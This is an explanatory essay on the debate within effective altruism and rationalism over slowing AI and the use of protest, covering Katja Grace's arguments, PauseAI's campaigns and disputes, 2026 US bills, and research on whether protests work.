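# The effective altruist and rationalist debate over using protest to slow AI

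## Why did Katja Grace argue in 2022 for considering a slowdown of AI?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its main discussion site is the EA Forum. The rationalist community, which gathers around the site LessWrong, tries to reason better and has long worried about advanced AI. The two groups overlap heavily, and many people in both regard AI as an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential.

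For years their main answer to that risk was technical alignment, which is research into making powerful AI systems pursue acceptable goals. Hardly anyone tried to slow AI down, and most people dismissed the idea when it came up. Since 2022 both communities have argued over whether a slowdown is desirable and whether public protest is a good way to get one. Plenty of people who want a slowdown doubt that protest will produce it.

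In December 2022, Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reopened the question of whether slowing AI was desirable. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) examined the reasons friends and colleagues had given her for not pursuing the idea, and found most of them weaker than their popularity suggested.

### The objections Grace was answering

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in both communities, had set out three of these reasons a few months earlier in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (2022), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. The first was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most damage to those most responsive to shaming, and firms like Facebook would take the lead. People worried about AI safety had helped to found the leading companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic), which took safety arguments more seriously than their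 rivals did. Alexander illustrated the choice with dates he admitted were made up, asking whether we would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048.

His worry about coordination also centered on China. American regulation might bind every American company but leave China free to continue, and an agreement with China sounded "really hard" to him. When he said so to people in AI policy, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

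Alexander thought the case for turning on the AI companies was "pretty slim". His last reason was that safety advocates benefited from friendly relations with them. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models. Safety research also recruits from among AI researchers in general, who might come to see hostile safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

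Others shared the fear of making enemies. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who expected regulation to fail because everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also expected that attempting it would lead AI researchers to see safety people as enemies and Luddites. Grace reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the top labs. Yudkowsky also thought restraint by the leading developers would only postpone the deadline. He argued that because graphics chips are everywhere and published methods keep improving, five more developers could destroy the world two years after the first one could.

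The idea of slowing AI had earlier defenders. Alexander linked to two posts in favour of it, and said that when he wrote on AI safety, readers asked him about slowing AI more than anything else. Grace complained that discussion tended to stop at the objections.

### A modest thesis

Grace argues that the first guess about whether to slow AI down ought to be "a strong 'probably'", and that people should think a decent amount before dismissing so large a class of actions. She does not claim that anyone should slow AI down, and says she has no strong view on whether any particular attempt is worth making.

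Grace's most firmly held view is that people in her circles judged slowing AI by a stricter standard than their own plan. They had spent about fifteen years on a plan to design a superhuman AI that would be safe and good, knowing it was absurdly ambitious, yet they dismissed a slowdown as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people. Grace thinks it is far from obvious that slowing AI is harder than designing a safe one, and that people would have given up on alignment in 2005 if they had brought the same attitude to it.

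Grace counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI. The first is a general drop in the speed of progress, as would happen if funding ran out. The second is moving people and money from riskier work, such as very large models, to other projects. The third is halting whole categories of work until there is strong confidence in their safety, which for some systems could mean for ever. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, fairly complained on the EA Forum that this definition was too broad. He would have kept the term for reducing the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and he pointed out that several of Grace's examples, such as shared best practices and restraint in releasing products, were already under way. He thought much of the essay defended AI policy in general. That seems right, so a reader can accept most of Grace's arguments without endorsing the pause that campaigners later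 asked for, a global halt to the most capable systems.

Grace argues that even a short delay could be worth having. She allows that huge efforts might slow AI by only a couple of years, but each year gives researchers time to work and relations between governments time to shift. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did over the pandemic in February 2020, so one year of delay might lead to several more. She also suspects that a year or two is too low a guess, since things that regulators or the public dislike are often delayed much longer.

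### Restraint without a world government

Grace argues that valuable technologies don't always get built. She lists technologies that she guesses would have been worth a lot of money but that moved far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. For example, from the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Her list also includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though no explicit international agreement prevents it. When someone in China edited the genes of human babies, Chinese authorities imprisoned that person.

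The closest parallel to AI is probably the moratorium on recombinant DNA, an early form of genetic engineering, because the researchers themselves stopped the work. Grace described it in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a June 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In the 1970s, some biologists were putting cancer-causing genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, when one of them realized that a strain that spread cancer between people could be a global disaster. Scientists called for a moratorium on that kind of work and got it, although many of their colleagues objected. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California then sorted experiments into classes, set precautions for each, and prohibited those in the top class.

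These cases refute the claim that economic pressure always wins, but they are weaker evidence that people can identify the dangerous technologies and stop those. The strep A ban looks like over-caution. When one of the interviewers raised this and asked Grace for a technology that really had been dangerous, she offered Asilomar, but conceded that she did not know how dangerous the experiments were. Nuclear energy is an awkward example because several countries held back power stations while the nuclear powers went on building warheads, and a slowdown that stopped useful kinds of AI but spared military ones would be a poor result. It is also unclear from Grace's list what caused the restraint, or whether protest played any part in it.

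Grace means something broader by coordination than the treaty most people picture. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand because nobody wants to eat it. Nobody wears Victorian dress either, though many people think it more handsome than modern clothes, because it would look odd. She argues that if advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might be enough to stop most of them, and stigma or similar laws in different countries could deter many of the rest. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a weakness in this argument. Nobody profits from eating sand, but a model slightly better than the last one usually makes its developer money without causing a catastrophe. The danger lies past some unknown threshold. For coordination of this kind to work, developers would have to agree that the *next* step is a bad bet, and a single company that disagreed could take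 it anyway.

Grace is less worried than most of her colleagues about persuading people. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and she had never found it hard to discuss the subject with taxi drivers or shop staff. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown, but says she has little evidence for this.

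Grace also responds to the worry that pushing for caution would alienate AI researchers. She denies that it betrays them, since most do not want to destroy the world and many already think the risk is serious. They might punish safety advocates for trying, but she objects to presenting that prediction as a moral duty of friendship. Any such duty would bind only the AI safety community, while everyone else also has a stake in the matter and owes the labs nothing.

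### The race, in numbers

Grace answers the race objection with a series of simple game theory models. In her model of an ordinary arms race, each of two sides loses 1 unit by building weapons, and a side with more weapons than the other takes 10 units from it. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither built than if both did.

She then adds a chance that what they build destroys everything, in which case each side loses 10. If that chance is 50% whenever anyone builds, a lone builder loses 1 for building and has equal chances of losing 10 and winning 10, for an expected loss of 1. The side that held back loses 10 either way, whether to the catastrophe or to the builder. If both build, neither can rob the other, and each has an expected loss of 6, made up of 1 for building and 5 for the risk.

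| Payoffs at a 50% chance of doom (A, B) | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A builds** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

Each side now does best by copying the other. If the other side builds, building is better (−6 rather than −10), and if it holds back, holding back is better (0 rather than −1).

Grace says that a low enough chance of doom makes the situation an arms race again, and a high enough chance makes building pointless. She does not give the exact thresholds, but they follow from her payoffs. Let *p* be the probability of doom if anyone builds.

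- If the other side holds back, building yields −1 + 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 9 − 20*p*. That beats 0 only when *p* is below 45%.
- If the other side builds, joining in yields −1 − 10*p* and holding back yields −10. Joining in is better as long as *p* is below 90%.

So below 45% each side should always build, above 90% neither should ever build, and in between each should match the other.

Mutual restraint can hold in that middle band, but at moderate levels of risk it takes a lot of trust, because neither side can be sure what the other will do. By the same arithmetic, at a 50% chance of doom, a side does better to build if it thinks its rival is more than 20% likely to build. At a 75% chance of doom, that threshold rises to 80%. Grace recommends restraint in this kind of game only together with talking to the opponent.

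She calls the parameters made up and remarks that human extinction is not ten times as bad as the cost of some research. If the harm from doom is set at 1,000 instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 45% to just under 1%, so two sides who trust each other should hold back even at quite small risks. The upper threshold stays at 90% however bad doom is, because in this game a second builder adds nothing to the danger. So someone who is sure that China will build anyway, and that joining in makes matters no worse, still has a reason to race.

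Grace's more elaborate model drops that assumption. Each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and each benefits from part of the other's safety work. In one example that seems to favor racing, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre outcome. The opponent puts everything into capabilities and is slightly more likely than you to waste a good outcome, and going all in on safety cuts your chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. Going all in on safety is still the better choice, because half of what you learn helps the opponent, and a rival's victory with some safety is better than your own with none. This result depends heavily on the opponent using half of your research, and the calculation would change if they ignored it. Grace doubts that the models are any good and uses them only to argue that it is not obvious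 whether a worried builder should go faster or slower, which is enough to answer people who treated the race as a settled reason to drop the subject.

### Would a delay make later progress more abrupt?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave two main reasons in a comment on LessWrong for being sceptical of actively slowing AI, leaving aside whether it was feasible. The first, which resembled Alexander's, was that public pressure might produce limits on computing power that bind companies with safety teams, while others escape the limits by saying that they only make powerful tools. The second has become one of the standard arguments against a pause. If labs stopped training larger models for some years, chips would keep getting cheaper and researchers would keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ended, or someone broke it, the next model could be far larger than the last,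 and advances that would otherwise have come in stages would come in one jump. People call this stock of unused inputs an overhang. Shah feared that it would make a takeover by a misaligned AI easier.

Grace had listed a version of this argument herself. Fast progress now may mean smoother progress, and safety research may be worth more when done on systems close to the dangerous ones, in which case it would be better to slow down later. She thought such considerations could go either way and did not try to settle them. The size of the problem depends on what gets slowed, since a ban only on large training runs lets the overhang grow, whereas limits on chip production, which she also suggested, would shrink it. The overhang also has to be large to cancel the benefit of the delay that created it, and neither Shah nor Grace tried to estimate how large.

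### What happened to the argument afterwards

The essay came fourth of 168 eligible posts in LessWrong's vote on the posts of 2022, according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, wrote in a review for that vote that the essay had probably been very influential, and that he and many others had shifted their strategies towards slowing AI around the time it was published.

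Habryka was unhappy with how some people then pursued a slowdown. He argued that technological progress has done so much for humanity that there should be a heavy presumption against stopping almost any technology, which only something like the risk of extinction can overcome. But the arguments that gained ground were about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships, and he thought anyone who accepted those as reasons to stop AI should also oppose many other technologies. He thought alliances with people who held these views were probably a good idea, but found it hard to be in one without blurring his own beliefs into those of his allies. Any campaign that needs many supporters will face the same problem, but it is not an objection to Grace's reasoning.

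By the time of the Hear This Idea interview, Grace had signed the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. She reasoned that even a failed letter would help the next attempt if it drew attention. She doubted the plan of letting a careful company build a lead and pause at the last moment, since six months was plausibly longer than any company would wait with such power within reach. She also rejected the idea that early calls for a slowdown use up a fixed stock of credibility, and thought of them as a bet that would be won if the danger became plainer. But she was still asking which kinds of slowdown would do any good. She granted that holding back products while the underlying technology improved could make things worse. She also said that "a whole new crop of arguments" had appeared since her essay, and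 that she knew of no good written account of them.

Protest hardly figures in Grace's argument. The essay lists eleven things that slowing AI could look like, most of them quiet, such as moving investments, agreeing precautions between labs, and changing how journals publish research. The third is getting people to stop advancing AI even if they disagree with you, through negotiation, payments, "public reproof, or other activistic means". The fourth, spreading the message that AI is becoming dangerous, includes going on television and organising people who are already worried. Neither mentions marches or pickets, which campaigners such as Holly Elmore argued for later. When one of the podcast's hosts asked Grace which actions deserved a closer look, and named protesting as a possibility, she didn't have a list. She picked out the idea that the United States might slow down by itself, a sacrifice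 that would show China it took the danger seriously.

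## Would public protest help or harm the effort to slow AI?

Grace published her essay a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and within months newspapers and parliaments were discussing AI risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The letter inspired the name of PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht that May. Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) recounts that the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

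In September 2023 the EA Forum ran an AI Pause Debate Week. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that a pause would itself make AI more dangerous, partly because safety researchers learn from working on better models. Her objection applies to a pause whether or not protest brings it about. Holly Elmore defended a pause but wrote mainly about how to win one. Elmore, an evolutionary biologist, left Rethink Priorities, an EA think tank, to organise protests and went on to lead PauseAI US.

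Some people give different answers to the two questions. That autumn, the LessWrong user jacobjacob brought Elmore together with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, for *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*. Miles was convinced that pausing would be better than not pausing, but not that campaigning for a pause would be better than not campaigning. Elmore replied that one of her co-organisers was surer of the campaign than of the pause.

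### Elmore's case for outside pressure

Elmore thought EA was using only half the available methods. Nearly all its AI work sought influence from the inside, through methods such as research at the companies or quiet policy advice, and almost nobody was applying pressure from outside. Her model came from her earlier work in animal welfare. The Humane League asks food companies for voluntary reforms but also holds protests, and more radical groups break into factory farms at night to film the conditions. Companies agree to reforms more readily when refusing would be worse for them.

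She expected the same in AI. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities, depended on companies for access to those models. Elmore argued that if the public were angry enough, companies might beg to be tested. Politicians would also find it easier to resist industry lobbyists if voters backed them. And a bold demand would widen the Overton window, making licensing or compulsory testing look moderate.

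She chose "pause" as the demand for practical reasons. A slogan has to be short. "Align AI" means little to most people, and someone who half understands it might conclude that the answer is to build more AI. "Regulate AI" could mean many incompatible things. "Pause AI" is hard to misread in a harmful way, and it shifts the burden of proof to companies, which would have to show their systems are safe before building them. One commenter objected that society has rarely asked this of inventors, and that the US began to require proof of safety for drugs only in 1938. Others answered that bridge builders and toy makers have to meet safety standards now.

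Elmore also thought the public was ready. In a YouGov poll of American adults in the week after the open letter, 58–61% supported a pause, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. In August 2023, YouGov and the AI Policy Institute found that 76% worried about extinction risks from AI and 82% wanted to go slowly. These 2023 polls are weak evidence of how much people cared. Commenters compared them with a poll in which almost half of American adults supported a ban on factory farming. One commenter's team had rerun that poll and found support close to 15%.

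Another commenter asked why campaigners should not go straight to policymakers if most people already agreed. The best answer is that politicians respond to voters who will remember an issue at an election, and few voters ranked AI that high. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes give the example of Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who agreed with PauseAI's position at a 2026 conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. This is one politician's remark, relayed by campaigners who were raising money, but it is what Elmore's argument would predict.

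### Politics, goodwill and tone

Elmore conceded that the biggest risk of public advocacy was making AI a partisan issue. She imagined Donald Trump adopting "Pause AI" as a slogan and his opponents then favouring faster development simply to oppose him. She didn't think campaigners could do much to prevent this beyond building a broad coalition, and she expected AI to become a political issue whether or not they protested. A commenter thought her discussion was too brief for so large a risk. He was pleased with how governments were treating AI and wanted to protect that momentum.

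The same commenter asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, published in May 2023, if pause protests had begun half a year earlier. Elmore's original post had already addressed the fear of losing goodwill, again with an example from animal welfare. The Good Food Institute could welcome Tyson Foods' investment in cultivated meat while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson. In her experience, radical vegans made people more willing to listen to reasonable ones. Another campaigner had found the opposite. When he told people he wanted to ban fur farming, they often said they disliked his group's tactics, meaning throwing paint on coats and releasing animals from cages, though his organisation had never done either.

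Elmore's critics also worried about tone. One commenter argued at length that outside pressure need not be hostile, and cited Martin Luther King as the model. He feared that an angry movement would make everyone reason worse, and thought it easier to go from considerate to confrontational than to go back. Elmore agreed that friendly tactics should come first and ruled out violence absolutely, but she did not rule out hostility later. She thought people who say they hate PETA, the animal rights group, often move towards its views anyway. The commenter said this reply left him more worried than before.

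Critics also complained that "pause" is not a policy, because it leaves out which systems should stop, for how long, and who would check. Elmore answered that legislatures write the details anyway, and that a campaign's job is to show what people want a law to achieve. That is reasonable for a slogan, but it leaves open what happens when a politician asks for the details. Campaigners then depend on the policy specialists whose caution they criticise.

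### Can a slogan be accurate?

On 29 September 2023, Elmore led a protest at Meta's building in San Francisco. Meta was publishing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, which nobody can recall once they are public. Miles went along with a sign that read "Careful Now". He told Elmore he wasn't sure what else he could fully endorse that would fit on a sign. Policy seemed so uncertain to him that it felt almost dishonest to shout for a measure he thought had at least a 20% chance of making things worse.

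Elmore thought he had misjudged what an audience takes in. In her view, people who see a "Pause AI" sign learn that AI is dangerous, that some people find this unacceptable, and that not building it is an option, but they don't learn a policy. She thought a slogan could leave out detail and still be true.

Beyond his discomfort with the wording, Miles doubted that one person could do both careful reasoning and political argument. He compared the first to making computer chips, which takes a sealed room and filtered air, and the second to mud wrestling. Someone who picks a phrase because it persuades may forget why and start to believe it, and someone who has shouted a view in public finds it harder to drop. Elmore thought people could switch between the two, and that rationalists were close to paranoid about contamination. She added that protesting had not been the easy or enjoyable option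 some of them imagined.

Both Elmore and Miles could cite the Meta protest in support of their views. Elmore had thought "don't share your model weights" was a plain message, but some people disliked the activist tone, others found it too technical, and people on Twitter accused her of implying that foreign companies couldn't build models as good as Meta's. The reaction supports her preference for a broader slogan, but it also shows how little control an organiser has over how the public interprets a message. By the end of the conversation, Miles had moved closer to her position. He suspected that rationalists' reluctance to consider advocacy was a failure of rationality, and he wanted somebody to do it, though he still didn't want to do it himself.

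### The "charter" dispute

Four months later, Elmore made an error that bore on the worry about accuracy. PauseAI US had planned a general protest at OpenAI for 12 February 2024. In January, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, the rules for customers of its public services, and news followed that it would work with the Pentagon. Elmore made ending that relationship the protest's "small ask", a topical demand to interest the press, alongside the permanent "big ask" of a pause. In the press release, she wrongly wrote that OpenAI had changed its charter, the company's founding statement of purpose and a much more serious document than the usage policy.

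By her own account, she had started using one word for both documents while drafting, and had half convinced herself that the more serious version was true. She was horrified when she noticed, and spent hours tracking down copies. She added a note to the corrected text, told the protesters' group chat, and decided to have a staff member check future announcements.

Mikhail Samin, who had attended the protest, accepted in *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (Samin, 2024) that the "charter" slip was honest. He objected that even the corrected message would make readers think OpenAI had changed its rules in order to do military work. The work OpenAI had announced was open-source cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it was in talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Its policy still forbade using its services to develop weapons. Because the policy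 covered only public services, the old version would not have stopped a separate contract with the Pentagon. Samin talked to three participants the next day who were surprised to learn all this, and he had warned Elmore in January that her wording could mislead.

Elmore replied that she knew the subject too well to see how a newcomer would read the text, and had not expected anyone to assume the work involved weapons. The word "deceptive" deeply hurt her. One commenter took no position on her intentions but thought the flyer was significantly misleading. He added that a reader who decides both sides are spinning the facts will probably do nothing, which favors the side with more power.

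Samin was right about the text, and haste explains the record better than a plan to deceive does. The news hook caused the damage, since neither document mattered to the case for a pause. Samin said he would not have objected to a general protest against OpenAI's recklessness. But he also wanted the EA community to set up some mechanism against misleading messages. Elmore refused to submit to one because PauseAI US was not an EA organisation. She accused the community of lacking courage and caring more about its standing with the AI companies than about the danger.

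### Do small protests make the cause look fringe?

Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK, offered a different defence of protest in spring 2024. He was protesting to have an organisation ready for later models, and did not claim that the protests of the day were achieving much. He put the chance that GPT-5 would cause extinction at about 1 in 10,000. Most people react late to exponential change, he argued, but at some point they will see that AI threatens their jobs. A movement that already exists can then grow quickly, so he considered the present size of AI protest a poor guide to its future, just as present models are a poor guide to future AI.

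Miller wanted the movement to become like the American sugar lobby. He quoted a politician who made one rude remark about the industry and then got angry calls for five weeks. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the callers thought their jobs were at stake, whereas Miller himself observed that hardly anyone had a strong personal interest in whether future AI gets built.

One commenter questioned Miller about whether a mass movement would show good judgement. Environmentalists had the science on their side, the commenter wrote, and still put enormous effort into opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops, while sober specialists at places like the American think tank RAND had shaped nuclear strategy without any crowds. Miller cited the abolitionists and suffragettes in response, and argued that AI is a simpler case than climate change because the demand is in the movement's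 name and is harder to distort. The commenter also warned that support for a movement can be hard to withdraw once the movement has grown.

In 2025 the argument moved to LessWrong, where a critic argued that people are wary of any organised group gathered to oppose something, particularly when the cause sounds strange. He said that many passers-by would first encounter the idea that AI could kill everyone at a small protest, and would dismiss it as a crank belief. He added that AI companies could encourage the public to associate protesters with vandalism or terrorism. He asked Elmore for evidence that protests like hers helped.

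Elmore called the theory that protests would backfire baseless and said small protests were the only way to get to big ones. A commenter who had taken part in campaigns over internet freedom and a German railway station remembered those protests being large from the start. Others pointed out that southern Germany had decades of environmental organising to draw on. Elmore acknowledged that attendance in San Francisco had stayed at around 25 to 40 people, though protests had spread to more cities. Neither side had measured what bystanders thought, and Elmore admitted that no dataset could settle the matter, so both sides relied mostly on intuition.

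Critics gained a more serious example in April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Reporters found that the suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI (2026) condemned the violence and said the man had posted 34 messages in about two years, held no role in the group and attended none of its events. Goldman quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both PauseAI and the more confrontational group Stop AI, who argued that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the existence of protest groups.

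The critics were right that a peaceful campaign could be blamed for violence it opposed. But giving up marches would not answer Weiss-Blatt's charge, which applies to anyone who warns of extinction. She named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing in particular.

### The quarrel between PauseAI and EA

An EA Forum thread in late 2024 collected reasons not to fund PauseAI. Contributors called its protests juvenile, its staff inexperienced in Washington and its crowds tiny. One accused protesters of calling AI executives evil, then rewatched the video and found they had chanted "reckless", which another commenter thought pretty tame. A third person complained about an embarrassing press release that turned out to come from Stop AI, whose founders Elmore had expelled from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law. If EA Forum readers confuse the two groups, the public probably does too.

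Much of the thread was about the merits of a pause itself. Several people opposed funding PauseAI because they opposed a pause, and one participant complained that the others were confusing the policy, the movement and the organisation. Better staff could remedy PauseAI's alleged inexperience, but the objection that a pause would delay cures for disease applies to any campaign for a pause, however well run.

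Late in 2025 Elmore announced that she no longer considered herself an EA. She wrote that EAs stayed away from her protests and then used the low turnout to dismiss the pause. She had a point, since their absence did make the protests smaller. But EA is small, and another Forum user had pointed out earlier that a protest of only EAs would be tiny even if they all came. Elmore also had some support in the community. Her posts on AI had generally drawn more approval than disapproval, and PauseAI US had ranked well in the Forum's donation vote the year before. Some who sympathised with a pause told her that her tone was driving them away.

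To make the protests bigger, organisers had to work with people who disliked AI for other reasons. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK marched in London with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on AI's present harms. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) called the march the largest ever protest focused specifically on AI. Miller had said beforehand that most people in AI safety favour such coalitions in theory but have misgivings when they meet the partners.

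*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a LessWrong post by someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, supports his view. The writer liked walking with people who wanted to prevent that, but most of the speeches were about other things, such as monopoly power or the evils of nuclear energy, and in one chant marchers told "techbros" to get back in the basement. At a discussion afterwards, one table agreed to demand a way to hide the AI button in apps like WhatsApp. A PauseAI volunteer replied that the march was aimed at journalists and the public, not at LessWrong, and that a diluted message did little harm. Miles had warned in 2023 that if you make three arguments, your opponents will answer the weakest, and the London march gave opponents many weak ones to answer.

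The quarrel over tone also divided the campaigners. In *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a 2026 announcement on LessWrong, the international group cut ties with Elmore's organisation because of her attacks on people's character. Commenters noted that she had called for a "Nuremberg Trial" of AI company employees, including safety researchers. Yudkowsky thought PauseAI had legitimate reasons to leave. Others thought its ban on attacking anyone's character went much too far, since people need to be able to say who is untrustworthy. Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, disagreed with some of her attacks but argued that saying what others didn't dare to say made it easier for them to follow. Asked for evidence that this works, he could offer only his own observation. The commenter who had feared in 2023 that Elmore would lose patience with considerate advocacy seems to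 have been right.

Some support remained. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), an attendee at a gathering of pause campaigners described moving towards their approach after finding the strategy more reasonable than expected. But da Rui and Fournes said that PauseAI, which had spent less than $600,000 in three years, had money only until October 2026.

### The 2023 predictions and the events of 2026

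Elmore predicted that demanding a pause would make strict regulation more realistic and push companies towards stronger safety measures. Her critics feared that protest would alienate the cause's allies in government and industry.

By December 2026 the US Congress was considering strict AI regulation. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This is close to the burden of proof Elmore wanted, though she would have applied it before development. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

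The companies' record on supporting limits is mixed. In 2026, San Francisco protesters asked chief executives to promise to stop if every other major lab did the same, a demand that addresses the race objection. *Open Thread 424* (2026) advertised the March protest on Astral Codex Ten, the blog where Scott Alexander had once thought the case for turning against the companies fairly weak. Trazzi (2026) noted in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that the campaign came after Anthropic had removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy. By contrast, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (November 2026).

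So the most pessimistic prediction, that protest would end cooperation with governments and companies, has not come true, but this does not show that protest helped. Nobody has traced the bills or OpenAI's proposal to the marches, and AI became far more powerful over the same three years, which would have alarmed politicians anyway. OpenAI's plan also differs from what the marchers asked for, because it would let development continue up to each limit, and past it once safeguards were in place.

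Whether protest has politicised the issue is harder to judge. Schiff and Representative Lori Trahan, who sponsors the third bill, are Democrats, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. Critics of protest could see this as the partisan split they feared, but Elmore had expected a split whether or not anyone protested.

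## Have protests changed votes, policies or technologies before?

Neither Elmore nor her critics had measured how people react to AI protests, but social scientists have studied much larger movements. In 2022 Social Change Lab, an EA-aligned non-profit, published a literature review by James Özden and Sam Glover on what protests achieve, with a confidence rating for each conclusion.

Özden and Glover had strong confidence that protest movements can have significant short-term effects, and that movements in North America and Western Europe can achieve their goals. They had medium confidence that movements can shift voting by 2–5% and public opinion by up to 10%. They had low confidence about effects on policy, where the evidence was mixed, and about effects on long-term opinion and policymakers' beliefs, where there was little evidence.

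A pause campaign most needs to change policy. Polls already showed more support than opposition for a pause before PauseAI existed, but the campaign still lacks a law or treaty. Social Change Lab also interviewed policymakers. Some thought most protest movements had little impact, though they named a few that had significantly changed British policy, mainly on animal welfare and climate.

The ratings concern what protest *can* do, which may be far from what it usually does. The lab focused on unusually influential movements with at least 1,000 active participants. It believed that most movements achieve little, but that a few large successes might still justify funding many groups. Elmore's protests were far smaller than the movements the lab focused on, and Özden acknowledged that almost no studies had examined small protests.

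More recent evidence also suggests that protests affect public opinion, but only modestly. Brehm and Gruhl (2024) found that Germans were 1.2% more likely to report concern about the climate in the 14 days after a climate protest, according to the Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in showing that they work. Two weeks is also too short to show a lasting change.

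### Counting studies

In *Initial research on social movements and protest*, a draft from March 2022, Social Change Lab rated its confidence in a claim as low if the claim had up to two supporting studies or mixed evidence, medium if it had three to six studies, and high if it had seven or more.

An EA Forum commenter called Jacob pointed out that this rule would support any conclusion if researchers ran enough studies. If they ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would show a significant effect by chance at the usual threshold, and under the rule those 50 would be strong evidence that it worked.

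Özden replied that the report had described its method badly. He said that he and Glover had looked for all the relevant papers, including any that found no effect, and that the important figure was the share with positive results. Of the five sound studies they found on voting, four showed significant effects and the fifth showed them in some contexts. He put the chance of five false positives in a row at 0.0003%, but his formula (0.05 to the fifth power) gives about 0.00003%, a tenth of that.

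That answers the example of the 1,000 studies, but it doesn't justify the ratings. Journals tend to publish positive results, as Özden granted, and five studies can all share the same flaw. Jacob later accepted that several of his complaints came from unclear wording, and he became somewhat more confident in parts of the work. He still thought the conclusions were overconfident given the methods.

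### Rain on the day of the protest

Michael Dickens, another EA Forum writer, re-examined the evidence in April 2025. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and would prefer to find that protests work. His main worry was that people tend to protest where a cause is already gaining support, so a county with big marches might have changed its vote without them. Dickens thought no amount of statistical adjustment could fix this. He also set aside laboratory experiments, in which participants read about a protest and report their views, because people may act differently in real life.

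He therefore used only natural experiments, in which chance takes the place of random assignment. Most of them relied on rain, which keeps people at home and falls regardless of local politics. Researchers can compare counties where it rained on the day of a nationwide protest with counties where it stayed dry. They use the difference between that day's rain and the normal amount for the place and date, since wet regions may vote differently from dry ones anyway. If the dry counties later move further towards the protesters' cause, the protests are the likely reason.

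Madestam and colleagues (2013) applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. Rain that day lowered the Republicans' later vote share by 1.55 points. They estimated that each extra protester brought the party about 13 more votes. The Democrats did not gain where it rained, which led Dickens to think the rallies had brought out supporters rather than converted opponents.

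Rain is an imperfect substitute for random assignment because neighbouring counties get the same storms. The 2,758 counties are therefore not 2,758 independent tests, and one band of rain over the wrong states could produce a false result. To check for this, Madestam and colleagues repeated the calculation with the rainfall on 627 other days, when there were no rallies to disrupt. Almost none of those days gave as large an effect as 15 April 2009. Rain on the protest day also did not predict the 2008 election results, which is what we would expect if the rallies caused the later change.

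Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) did the same for the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970. Places where it rained that day showed weaker support for environmental spending in surveys years later and had more birth defects, which pollution can cause, in the 1980s. Rain on other dates predicted neither. Dickens rated the study highly, but its results fit together oddly. The demonstrations presumably worked by changing opinion, yet the link between rain and opinion is too weak on its own to rule out chance, while the link with birth defects is statistically very strong. The link with opinion was clearer among people who were under 20 on the first Earth Day. Survey answers are noisy, so the mismatch doesn't necessarily invalidate the study.

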